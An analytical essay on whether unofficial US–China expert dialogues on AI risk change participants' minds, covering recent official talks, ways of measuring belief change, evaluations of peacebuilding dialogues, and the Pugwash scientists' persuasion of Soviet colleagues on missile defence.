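# What makes cross-national expert dialogues on AI risk change participants' minds

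## Unofficial expert dialogues on AI risk and what counts as changing a mind

Unofficial expert dialogues on AI risk are private meetings at which scientists, former officials and policy scholars from rival states, chiefly the United States and China, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Some meetings end with a published text, while after others the participants just tell colleagues what they heard. The organisers hope participants will come to see the dangers, or one another, differently. It is an open question whether that happens, and whether some ways of running a meeting make it more likely.

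One such meeting took place in Thailand in May 2024, around the time American and Chinese officials were holding their first government talks on AI in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) drew on interviews with two of the Americans involved: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously. Their group had been meeting for years. In an earlier exercise, its members acted out an accident between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit a plane and killed the other's pilot, and the first country explained that the algorithm had gone wrong and nobody had intended the strike. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this, because a country could not prove an accident unless it had already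 worked for a long time on safety standards and on openness about its systems.

The former official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". By this account, they had come wanting to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would have to go into detail. The claim that they changed their minds comes from an American, the exercise was designed partly to make an American point, and DefenseScoop quoted no Chinese participant. Even if the account is right, it doesn't establish whether the Chinese experts changed their view of how dangerous such weapons were or only changed what they were willing to talk about.

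### The three tracks

Diplomats sort international talks into "tracks". Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments, though they may have ties to them. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some officials take part in a personal capacity.

The boundary between Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues is less firm than the labels suggest. The same former official recalled an argument over acceptable error rates in which "a Chinese official" proposed a 75% safety level. When the Americans asked about the other 25%, he answered with something like "What's the cost of that? One dead American?", though he may have been joking. If the speaker held office at the time, that session of a Track II series was in fact Track 1.5.

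Organisers often hold such meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what was said but not to reveal who said it. This frees people to try out ideas that their own governments would dislike. It also makes it harder to tell later whether the meeting worked, since an outsider may learn that somebody conceded a point without learning who it was or what that person thought before.

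Governments have several reasons to tolerate unofficial dialogues. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, set out some of them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). One is deniability. Experts can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap, and both governments can disown the results or adopt the parts they like. Serving officials also don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every issue, and they lack some of the knowledge. Much of the expertise in AI is in companies and universities, so a group of diplomats may include nobody who has tested a frontier model.

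The unofficial participants stay in contact with the state. The American team bound for Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards. The anonymous former official said this was usually done by talking to old colleagues "over a beer", and assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans. That was acceptable because the Americans wanted the information to reach Beijing, and an intelligence report would get it there faster.

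### The dialogues now running

*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, cites a count of 12 unofficial, or Track II, dialogues between China and the West by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI in national security began in 2019 and includes policy experts and former officials. Another series, which met in Thailand, took up AI in about 2018, with retired officers and former officials on the American side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together prominent computer scientists from China and Western countries since 2023. They have a Cold War precedent in the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met from 1957. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, also convenes Track II meetings between American and Chinese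 AI experts.

Participants credit these meetings with influencing what governments discuss. One of the Americans in Thailand told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping without Track II work to make officials comfortable with the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, likewise write that the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings helped lay the groundwork for Geneva. Both claims may be true, but they concern government agendas, and an official can grow comfortable with a topic without any participant in the unofficial meetings changing their mind.

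### Official US–China talks on AI

The official record is short. Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their November 2023 summit, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting produced two separate, fairly polite readouts but no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chip exports. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the two sides expected different conversations and sent different kinds of people. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic".

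One result came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk stopped for two years, until Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a government dialogue. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Trump sounded less enthusiastic in a television interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, saying that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them on while the two countries were competing.

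The talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry described this round as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (quoted in Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. A day later, Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the two sides had agreed on a dialogue, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI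 incidents.

Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a poor record. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on one of these lines, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

In November the agenda widened. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the new dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he announced after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American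 laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four things a dialogue might change

"Changing a mind" can mean at least four things, and a participant can undergo any one of them without the others.

The most obvious change of mind is a change in someone's estimate of a risk, meaning how likely they think some harm is or how bad it would be. Suppose a participant arrives believing there is a 2% chance that terrorists will use an AI model to build a biological weapon within five years, and leaves believing the chance is 10%. That person has changed their mind about the risk, whatever they now think governments should do about it. In the Green-Land exercise, the corresponding figure is the chance that a state will mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack.

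People who agree on a risk often differ in their policy preferences, meaning their views about what governments or companies should do. Singer regards the most extreme AI risks as real and wants the two governments to compare methods of testing for them, but rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. A Chinese specialist could fully share Singer's estimate of the risk and still think that bargain the obvious one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts the newsletter article surveys, favours exchanging incident reports and methods of evaluating models, but says that China would not accept a place in frameworks that the United States had defined alone. That objection is about who writes the rules, so better evidence about the danger would not settle it.

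A belief about the other side is a view of what the other country's experts believe, fear or intend. Shanahan reports that the Americans and the Chinese in his group talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons for some time, until both put their definitions in writing and saw that they meant different things by the term. An American could learn this and remain just as worried about such weapons, but understand more accurately what Chinese colleagues had been saying.

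Kimmel's small poll suggests that this kind of belief matters a great deal. Seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people from Track II or AI safety work, rated twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics valuable, but they disagreed about feasibility, which is partly a judgement about how the other government will behave. The former officials gave only two topics more than a 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Years of meetings may have made its members hopeful, or hopeful people may be more likely to join. The second explanation is a selection effect, in which a difference that existed before the dialogue is mistaken for its result. A single poll of thirteen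 people found through professional contacts and referrals cannot show which explanation is correct.

Trust in particular people is the narrowest of the four. It differs from the trust between states that commentators usually mean. When the incident channel was still a proposal, George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua answered in effect that substance need not wait, because the two countries had only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. Edelman similarly says the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings rest on mutual interest. Personal trust can grow whichever view is right. An American engineer may come to believe one Chinese counterpart's report of a failed safety test, and call that person when something odd happens, while trusting the Chinese government no more than before.

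Any of these changes might have nothing to do with a meeting. Singer writes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", which implies that a good many Chinese experts or officials changed their views between 2024 and 2026. But Singer's example is a laboratory's own work. Shanghai AI Lab built tests for extreme risks and got results that a co-founder of the American company Anthropic called similar to his own firm's. Researchers who see a model do something dangerous in their own tests do not need foreign experts to persuade them. Belief change in the strict sense is therefore a lasting change in what a participant privately believes, caused by the dialogue. This excludes opinions that fade within a month and polite concessions that nobody meant.

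### Agreeing on a text

A joint statement is a text that participants from several countries agree to publish under their own names or their organisers'. It is the most visible thing a dialogue can produce, but signatures alone don't show that minds changed, because a group can sign without any of the four things changing.

People can sign a joint statement without changing their minds, sometimes because they all held the view already. This is true of official agreements as well as unofficial ones. Biden and Xi could affirm in Lima that a computer should not launch nuclear missiles even if neither had ever thought it should. Sometimes the signers attach different meanings to the same words. Kimmel points out that Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and that such words may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology against foreign threats. Suppose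 ten experts sign a sentence calling for secure and controllable AI. Five are thinking of a developer who can shut down a misbehaving model, and five of a state that does not depend on foreign suppliers. If questioned in private, each expert could give the same answers before and after the meeting.

Kimmel lists other motives governments can have for signing, including adding an achievement to an otherwise quarrelsome summit, looking like a responsible power, and delaying binding rules. In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They could have agreed on the name without changing their opinions about the technology.

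Participants can also change their minds without a published statement. If the former official's account of the Green-Land exercise is correct, some left it with a new view of accidents.

### Four features of design

Organisers control several things that might make participants more likely to change their minds. Selection is the choice of whom to invite, and in Shanahan's group it favoured people who could return to the Pentagon and be heard. Informality covers privacy and unscripted contact; the Americans asked DefenseScoop to hold its story until after the Thailand meeting. Duration is how long a series runs and how often participants meet. A shared technical task is work that participants from both sides do together to make something checkable, such as the definitions of autonomous weapons that the group wrote down or the guidelines for testing military AI that it hoped to finish in Thailand.

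Shanahan's group had all four features at once for years. If its members did change their minds, researchers cannot tell from that one series which feature was responsible, or whether members would have changed their minds anyway. To separate the effects of the four features, researchers would need to compare dialogues that have some of them but not others, and find out what participants believed before they arrived.

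## How a change of mind can be measured

Researchers can use six kinds of evidence to judge whether a dialogue changed anyone's mind. From weakest to strongest, these are the organisers' impressions, the participants' recollections, what participants said in public before and after, private surveys before and after, surveys that also cover people who did not attend, and comparisons between applicants admitted and turned away by lottery. The stronger kinds cost more and intrude more on the meeting.

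### Impressions and memories

Organisers sit through the discussions, so they notice when someone drops an objection or starts to use the other side's vocabulary. Brookings, which runs the dialogue with Tsinghua, credits Track II meetings with improving mutual understanding. That may well be right, but organisers see only how people behave during the meetings, and they have reasons to see success.

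Nadim Rouhana's *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000), a chapter for the US National Research Council, explains why. Rouhana, who had run meetings between Israelis and Palestinians, was writing about problem-solving workshops, which are small, private, facilitated meetings where members of rival groups analyse a conflict together instead of bargaining. Organisers have spent money and effort on these workshops and staked their professional identity on them. They can also overstate the results without meaning to. A facilitator from abroad may see little of the conflict outside the workshop, and if a dozen participants come to trust one another, may report that trust has grown between two nations. The participants are less likely to think so, because they live with the conflict.

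Organisers can also point to a joint statement, though it does not show whether anyone changed their mind. In October 2025, for example, an American and a Chinese organisation held the eighth round of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. Over four days the participants discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks, and they agreed on recommendations, which appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

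Asking participants whether the meeting changed their minds is an unreliable way to find out. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) begins with a poll from Alabama's 2017 Senate election that asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. In the poll, 29% said more likely. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway, not that the allegations had made them like him better. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, when people report their current opinion instead of how it has changed. People also tend to recall their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

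An expert who has feared AI-designed pathogens for ten years could easily make the same substitution. If asked whether a dialogue made her more worried, she might say yes and mean only that she was already worried.

Graham and Coppock recommend splitting the question in two. The interviewer first asks for the person's present opinion, and then what it would have been without the information. In late 2019 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans, asking how much they supported impeaching Donald Trump and then how much they would have supported it if they had not known about the withholding of military aid to Ukraine. About 72% gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was 0.16 on a seven-point scale. In experiments where the true effect was known, the usual question got the direction of the effect wrong far more often than the split question did. This finding still holds after the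 four corrections in the article's *Errata*. The split question still measures only what people believe changed their minds. As Rouhana points out, people may not notice a change in their own views, and those who have spent a week at a workshop may exaggerate its effect to justify the time.

### What participants say in public

Unlike interviews, articles, speeches and testimony from before a dialogue don't depend on anyone's memory. Senior experts tend to leave plenty of this material. A researcher could compare everything that twenty participants wrote about AI risk in the two years before a meeting with what they wrote in the two years after.

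Public statements may not reveal a change of mind, because they reflect what people are willing to say. Rouhana notes that participants who speak with understanding about an adversary risk being accused of siding with the enemy, so they may keep quiet or reword what they learned. During the 1998 referendum campaign on the Northern Ireland peace agreement, a Unionist leader who supported the agreement admitted to saying "responsibility sharing" instead of "power sharing" because it was better received. Anyone relying on the leader's speeches would have underestimated how far the leader's views had moved.

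It is just as easy to mistake a new public statement for a change of mind. Suppose a Chinese scholar first writes about losing control of AI a month after a dialogue and a week after a senior official raised the subject. The scholar may have learned something at the meeting, or may have held the same view for years and only now feel free to express it.

### Private surveys before and after

Researchers can give participants the same anonymous questionnaire shortly before a meeting and again afterwards. This way, they don't have to rely on participants' memories, and because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defend them to colleagues at home. Experts have given probabilities this way in forecasting experiments on AI risk, so the request is not strange.

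A short web search found no published before-and-after survey of participants in any cross-national dialogue on AI, including US–China dialogues. Organisers may have unreleased results.

The closest study the search found, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people there,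 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the shift look bigger than it was, since the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down, and 54 stayed in the same band.

People who knew little about the subject moved most. Nine of those 15 went up and none went down. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down. Two people are far too few to show that argument makes experts less worried. But participants in a Track II meeting on AI are mostly specialists, so the large shift among newcomers is a poor guide to what would happen there.

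The Harvard survey has limits even as a measure of its own audience. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the audience was not sceptical. Everyone could guess which answer the speaker hoped for, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have led some people to give higher answers. The second survey took place the same evening, so it is not known whether the 29 still held the same views by the summer.

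Rouhana calls the fading of new insights "unlearning". He saw signs of it in two Israeli–Palestinian groups that met repeatedly over several years. At each meeting, some participants could not apply what they had learned earlier to the latest events, particularly when relations outside the groups had turned hostile. A questionnaire on the last afternoon of a dialogue could not detect this, so researchers would have to ask again months later.

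Rouhana also had doubts about using questionnaires at all. They alert people to what the researcher is interested in and make the meeting feel artificial, and many participants resent being experimental subjects. Questionnaires would also give participants little anonymity in a US–China dialogue. If 20 people attend and only one is a retired Chinese officer who works on nuclear policy, a form that asks for nationality and profession identifies that person.

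### Adding people who did not attend

Even a lasting change of mind may be due entirely to events outside the dialogue, such as a laboratory releasing an alarming model or a government changing its position between the two surveys. To account for this, researchers can ask the same questions of similar people who did not attend the meeting.

Researchers could ask experts invited to a dialogue, and comparable experts who were not invited, whether developers should have to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them.

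| | Agree before | Agree after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitees | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Comparable non-invitees | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Gap between the groups | 30 points | 35 points | 5 points |

Surveying both groups only after the meeting could lead someone to overestimate the dialogue's effect. The gap between the groups was then 35 points, but 30 of those points were there beforehand because the organisers had invited people who were already inclined to agree. To remove this selection effect, researchers subtract the other group's change from the participants' change, which gives (90 − 80) − (55 − 50) = 5 points. Statisticians call the result a difference in differences.

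The estimate of 5 points depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved alike without the dialogue, so that the invitees would have gone from 80% to 85% anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have done, and the assumption could be wrong in several ways. For example, invitees probably follow AI news more closely than their colleagues do. If recent news alone would have taken them from 80% to 90%, the dialogue had no effect.

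Only 20% of the invitees disagreed at the start, compared with 50% of the others, so a smaller share of the invitees could be persuaded. If nobody switched from agreeing to disagreeing, half of the doubters among the invitees changed their minds, compared with a tenth among the others. By this measure, the dialogue looks much more persuasive than it does from the 5-point figure.

Another problem is that participants may talk to people in the comparison group. Organisers want participants to go home and tell colleagues what they heard, as the Americans in the Thailand series did at the Pentagon. If some of those colleagues are in the comparison group, the dialogue may have caused part of that group's 5-point rise, and researchers who subtract the whole rise would understate the dialogue's effect. They can at least check the main assumption by surveying both groups several times before the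 meeting. If the two groups' views changed in parallel over the previous year, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the dialogue.

Estimates from groups this small should also be treated with caution. In a meeting of 20 people, a rise in agreement from 80% to 90% is two more people, and in a comparison group of 20, a rise from 50% to 55% is one more. The estimated effect of the meeting is the difference between the two, which is one person.

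Rouhana describes one study of this general kind, in which David Bargal and Haviva Bar (1992) compared Arab and Jewish high-school students who took part in workshops with students who did not, in each year from 1984 to 1988. Attitudes became more favourable in some years and less favourable in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that the changes might have more to do with major political events than with the workshops. If they had studied only one of the favourable years, the workshops could have looked successful. They also suspected that their questionnaires had missed some of the change, and recommended adding qualitative methods.

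### Drawing lots

Random assignment deals with selection directly. An organiser with 40 suitable candidates and 20 places could draw lots and invite the other 20 to the next meeting. The two groups would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody had thought to measure, so any systematic difference that appeared later would come from the invitation.

Rouhana lists practical objections to random assignment, namely the need for a large pool of candidates, the ethics of using people in a conflict as subjects, and the loss of confidentiality once the workshop becomes research data. Organisers of AI dialogues also object because they choose many participants for the people they can contact afterwards, and they won't let chance decide whether a retired general attends.

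Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of small samples either. If half of the experts in a field hold some view, and researchers randomly split 40 of them into two groups of 20, the groups will typically differ by about 16 points by chance. To reliably detect a true effect of 5 points with a single yes-or-no question, researchers would need more than 1,500 people in each group. Concordia AI counts 12 dialogues between China and the West, which would supply about 240 people in total if each had 20 participants. Researchers could get more precise estimates by asking for probabilities instead of yes or no and by accounting for each person's earlier answer, but a single meeting is still unlikely to give a conclusive result.

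A more practical approach is to invite everyone and randomise what they do. Organisers could draw lots to decide which half of the participants write a glossary together and which half only discuss the same terms. Rouhana sketched a similar experiment, in which groups would spend two 90-minute sessions on one of four activities: explaining each side's political needs, sensitivity training, discussing forgiveness, or learning to negotiate. Researchers would then compare how the groups thought about the conflict. He suggested trying such designs on students, for whom the practical and ethical problems are smaller, but retired officials might react differently.

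A dialogue can do harm, since Cuhadar and Dayton report in *The Social Psychology of Identity and Inter-group Conflict* that contact between rival groups sometimes perpetuates hostility.

### What reviews of unofficial dialogue found

Organisers have run unofficial dialogues in violent conflicts since the 1960s. There is more evidence on these dialogues than on those about AI, but most of it comes from the weaker kinds of measure.

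The United States Institute of Peace funded two reviews. The more recent, *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), is a "meta-synthesis", a qualitative review that draws themes from studies that used different methods. Unlike a meta-analysis, it does not combine measured effects into an average, so it does not show how large the typical effect is. It covers only dialogue between identity groups in escalated, long-running conflicts.

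Fisher and colleagues found that most dialogues appeared to improve how participants thought and felt about the other group. Empathy and trust usually grew in dialogues that aimed at better relationships, but researchers could seldom explain why. One study, for example, documented a rise in trust after a Georgian–Abkhaz dialogue but did not establish the cause. Findings conflict on whether new attitudes last, and in some cases the gains reversed after people went home, especially where the conflict continued. Few researchers had used randomised experiments. For problem-solving dialogues, which are closer to Track II talks on AI, most of the evidence comes from single case studies and concerns whether ideas reached negotiators more than whether participants changed their minds. Fisher and colleagues warn that "some evidence is dubious" and call parts of their own guidance tentative.

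Some of the doubt comes from gaps in the evidence, as the earlier review shows. In *USIP Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer*, Carstarphen and Shapiro (2016) reviewed the files of 105 dialogue projects that the institute had funded between 1992 and 2015. They studied 23 of these more closely, interviewing 129 staff, participants and local experts connected with projects in Colombia, Israel and the Palestinian territories, and Pakistan. Most of the files held only project leaders' and participants' own accounts of their work. Most projects had no record of what people had thought beforehand and no comparison with people who had not taken part.

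Carstarphen and Shapiro found that successful projects more often worked with partner organisations. Partners might help projects succeed, or capable organisers might attract partners, and self-reports cannot distinguish the two explanations. Some project leaders, competing for grants, had promised more than they could deliver, a problem Carstarphen and Shapiro call overclaiming. Their projects then looked like failures beside others that had promised little. Only 28% of projects had an explicit theory of change, an account of how their activities were supposed to produce the intended results.

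Rouhana had made much the same complaint sixteen years earlier. He wrote that a workshop can affect a conflict through its participants only if they learn something, retain it when they return home, and use it in what they say and do. He found anecdotes supporting each step but no proper evidence. He proposed that organisers state in advance which activity should change which belief, so that someone could check whether it did.

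Organisers have been slow to adopt the habit. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a Canadian research centre's summary of a special journal issue on best practice, criticises the many organisers who still "trust their gut" and never write down their aims. The Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Monitoring Dialogue in Conflict-Affected Contexts* is a practical guide meant to help organisers collect more standardised data, so that others can compare dialogues.

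Others doubt that a single test would suit meetings with such different aims. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* proposes a "Reflective Practice Model", in which evaluators take successive snapshots of a dialogue as it goes on. These could show when views shifted and whether they shifted back, which a single survey at the end cannot. Without a comparison group, they would not show that the dialogue caused the shifts.

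### What the advice for AI dialogues rests on

Organisers of AI dialogues cannot wait for better studies, but they do have a guide. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers unofficial meetings about catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. The participants it has in view are mainly technical experts, with at least some from the United States and China.

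Guest and colleagues advise organisers to take money from non-partisan sources. The Pugwash conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics saw as biased towards communism. Organisers should encourage participants to work out the truth together instead of negotiating, give them time to socialise, and apply the Chatham House Rule. Facilitators should point out when people are talking past each other, and split a deadlocked meeting into smaller groups. Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people who will engage constructively, considering participants from third countries, meeting somewhere fairly neutral such as Singapore or Switzerland, and providing translators or a glossary. They suggest that organisers consider publishing a summary afterwards, so that experts in each country know that those in the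 other are worried too. To avoid doing harm, organisers should keep participants from sharing technical details that would help someone build more powerful systems.

This is sensible advice, and Guest and colleagues are frank about its three sources. The first was accounts of three sets of past meetings: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They found these through a search they describe as non-systematic, and relied most on Pugwash, partly because so much has been written about it. Historians write less about meetings that achieved nothing, so a method that worked at Pugwash may also have failed in places nobody has studied. The second source was mostly two handbooks by experienced organisers of Track II talks, who were concerned mainly with violent conflicts, often between groups within one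 country. The third was their own judgement, and they say they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues in particular. They tell organisers to depart from a recommendation where the reason for it does not seem to apply.

Guest and colleagues did not measure participants' beliefs, so their guide is best read as a list of plausible hypotheses. Some of its recommendations would make changes of mind harder to measure. If organisers choose people who are already keen to cooperate on AI safety, the invitees will start out much nearer to 80% agreement than to 50%. If organisers also keep participants' names confidential, which the guide suggests considering, outsiders cannot compare what those people wrote before and after the meeting. Organisers could still measure change by privately asking participants five questions before the meeting and again six months later, and asking the same questions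 of candidates they considered but did not invite.

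## How American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists about missile defence

The Pugwash conferences are the best-documented case in which an unofficial dialogue seems to have changed experts' minds. In early 1964 a senior Soviet physicist told American colleagues that their argument against missile defences was crazy. That summer he told one of them that it was not so crazy. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

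The fullest account of what happened in between is in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in Moscow archives. There is good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds, and weaker evidence that they changed Soviet policy.

### Pugwash and the study group

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell announced a manifesto, written with Albert Einstein, that called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 scientists did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had a home and offered to pay for the meeting, as Spencer recounts in *Pugwash and the Bomb* (2007). The conferences have continued since. Participants attend as individuals, although the Soviet government decided which of its invited scientists could go. In 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance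 to discuss nuclear policy together.

A smaller Soviet–American study group grew out of the Pugwash conferences. The idea first came up at the 1960 meeting in Moscow, according to *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (Kubbig 1998). Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet side.

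Sources disagree about when the group met. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) writes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that it met after Pugwash conferences from 1961 to 1975, while the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) writes in *The emergence of cooperation* that it met for ten years from 1965. If Adler is right, the group had not yet started when the most important conversations took place in 1964, and the scientists were meeting through Pugwash and private visits.

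### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is meant to intercept incoming nuclear missiles. In 1961 the Soviet Union became the first country to intercept a ballistic missile, and it soon began building a defence around Moscow, as the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense*. Some American scientists had come to believe that such systems would make both countries less safe.

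The American scientists first argued that a country could probably cancel out its rival's spending on interceptors for less money. A defence has to stop nearly every warhead, because a single one can destroy much of a city, and the attacker can hide real warheads among cheap decoys.

The rival is then likely to build more weapons. Nobody can be sure how well interceptors would work in a war, so a cautious government assumes they would work well and adds enough warheads to overwhelm them. According to von Hippel, when the Soviet Union built 64 interceptors around Moscow, the United States responded with missiles that each carried several warheads, adding thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

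The least obvious part of the argument concerns a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to attack. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's before they could be launched. Without defences, the victim could still retaliate with 200, which should be enough to deter anyone. Now suppose each country also has 300 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. They would be little help against a full attack of 1,000, since 700 would get through, but they would stop all 200 warheads in a weakened retaliation. Both governments would therefore know that the country that struck first might escape punishment.

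The same figures show how a defence could speed up the arms race. If one country built 300 interceptors, the other would have a reason to build 1,500 more warheads. To be sure of landing 200 warheads after a surprise attack, it would now need 2,500 instead of 1,000. A fifth of the 2,500 would survive the attack, and the interceptors would stop 300 of those 500.

The American scientists concluded that the two countries should agree to limit ABM systems. They proposed this to Soviet scientists in conversations in 1964, according to von Hippel's 1989 article *Arms Control Physics*.

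### Why the argument was unfamiliar

If the Americans were right, a country could make itself safer by leaving its cities undefended, which is hard to accept on first hearing. Timerbaev sums up the Soviet leadership's position as "defense is good, offense is evil". Soviet military planners also wanted to be able to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so they were unlikely to object to missile defence on the grounds that it rewards striking first.

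The Soviet scientists were not much readier than the generals to accept that each side should keep the power to devastate the other. Even those at Pugwash did not accept this at first, and the Americans "worked hard to persuade them", according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

The American scientists were asking Soviet scientists to accept an idea that many well-informed people in Washington still rejected. Adler quotes a historian's finding that most senior American officers thought such theories "odd", since they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not defend its cities even if it could.

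### Millionshchikov in 1964

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann tells the story of the crazy paper in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, part of an interview recorded in October 1997. He and two colleagues presented a paper on the dangers of putting ABM systems around cities at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, held from 27 January to 1 February 1964. His colleagues were Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Carl Kaysen, until recently deputy to the president's national security adviser. As a courtesy, they showed the paper to the Soviet delegation first, and the two groups met for breakfast the next morning.

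Nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Then Millionshchikov quoted Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in modern physics had to be crazy, and said that the paper amply met this requirement. He said that people in Moscow recognised him from his pictures and asked what Soviet scientists could do about American missiles. He told them not to worry, because Soviet science would build a defence. The Americans tried not to laugh when he added that a Soviet government that took their advice "would not receive a single vote at the next election".

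In *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Gell-Mann describes a physics conference he attended that summer at Dubna, in the Soviet Union. Millionshchikov worked in a different field and had no obvious role at the conference, but he went from table to table in the cafeteria until he found Gell-Mann. Millionshchikov reminded him of the paper and of the verdict he himself had given on it. Then he said, "Well, it's not so crazy", got up and went back to Moscow. Gell-Mann believed that Millionshchikov had made the trip only to deliver that message.

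In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann was recalling events from 33 years earlier, and he misdated the American–Soviet summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, to 1965 instead of 1967. His date for Dubna is more reliable because he remembered hearing two physicists there report a famous experiment of that year. The conference proceedings that Adler cites also confirm the Udaipur paper, though they credit it only to Ruina and Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann is the only source for the conversation in the cafeteria.

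Even if Gell-Mann remembered every word, the two remarks may not show that Millionshchikov changed his mind. At the breakfast Millionshchikov was speaking in front of his own delegation, most of whom, Gell-Mann thought, were afraid to speak. He may have been reciting the official line while privately finding the paper reasonable. At Dubna he may have been passing on a message from others. Gell-Mann took it that way, concluding that somebody had got the ideas "into the establishment", which describes Soviet institutions rather than Millionshchikov's own opinion.

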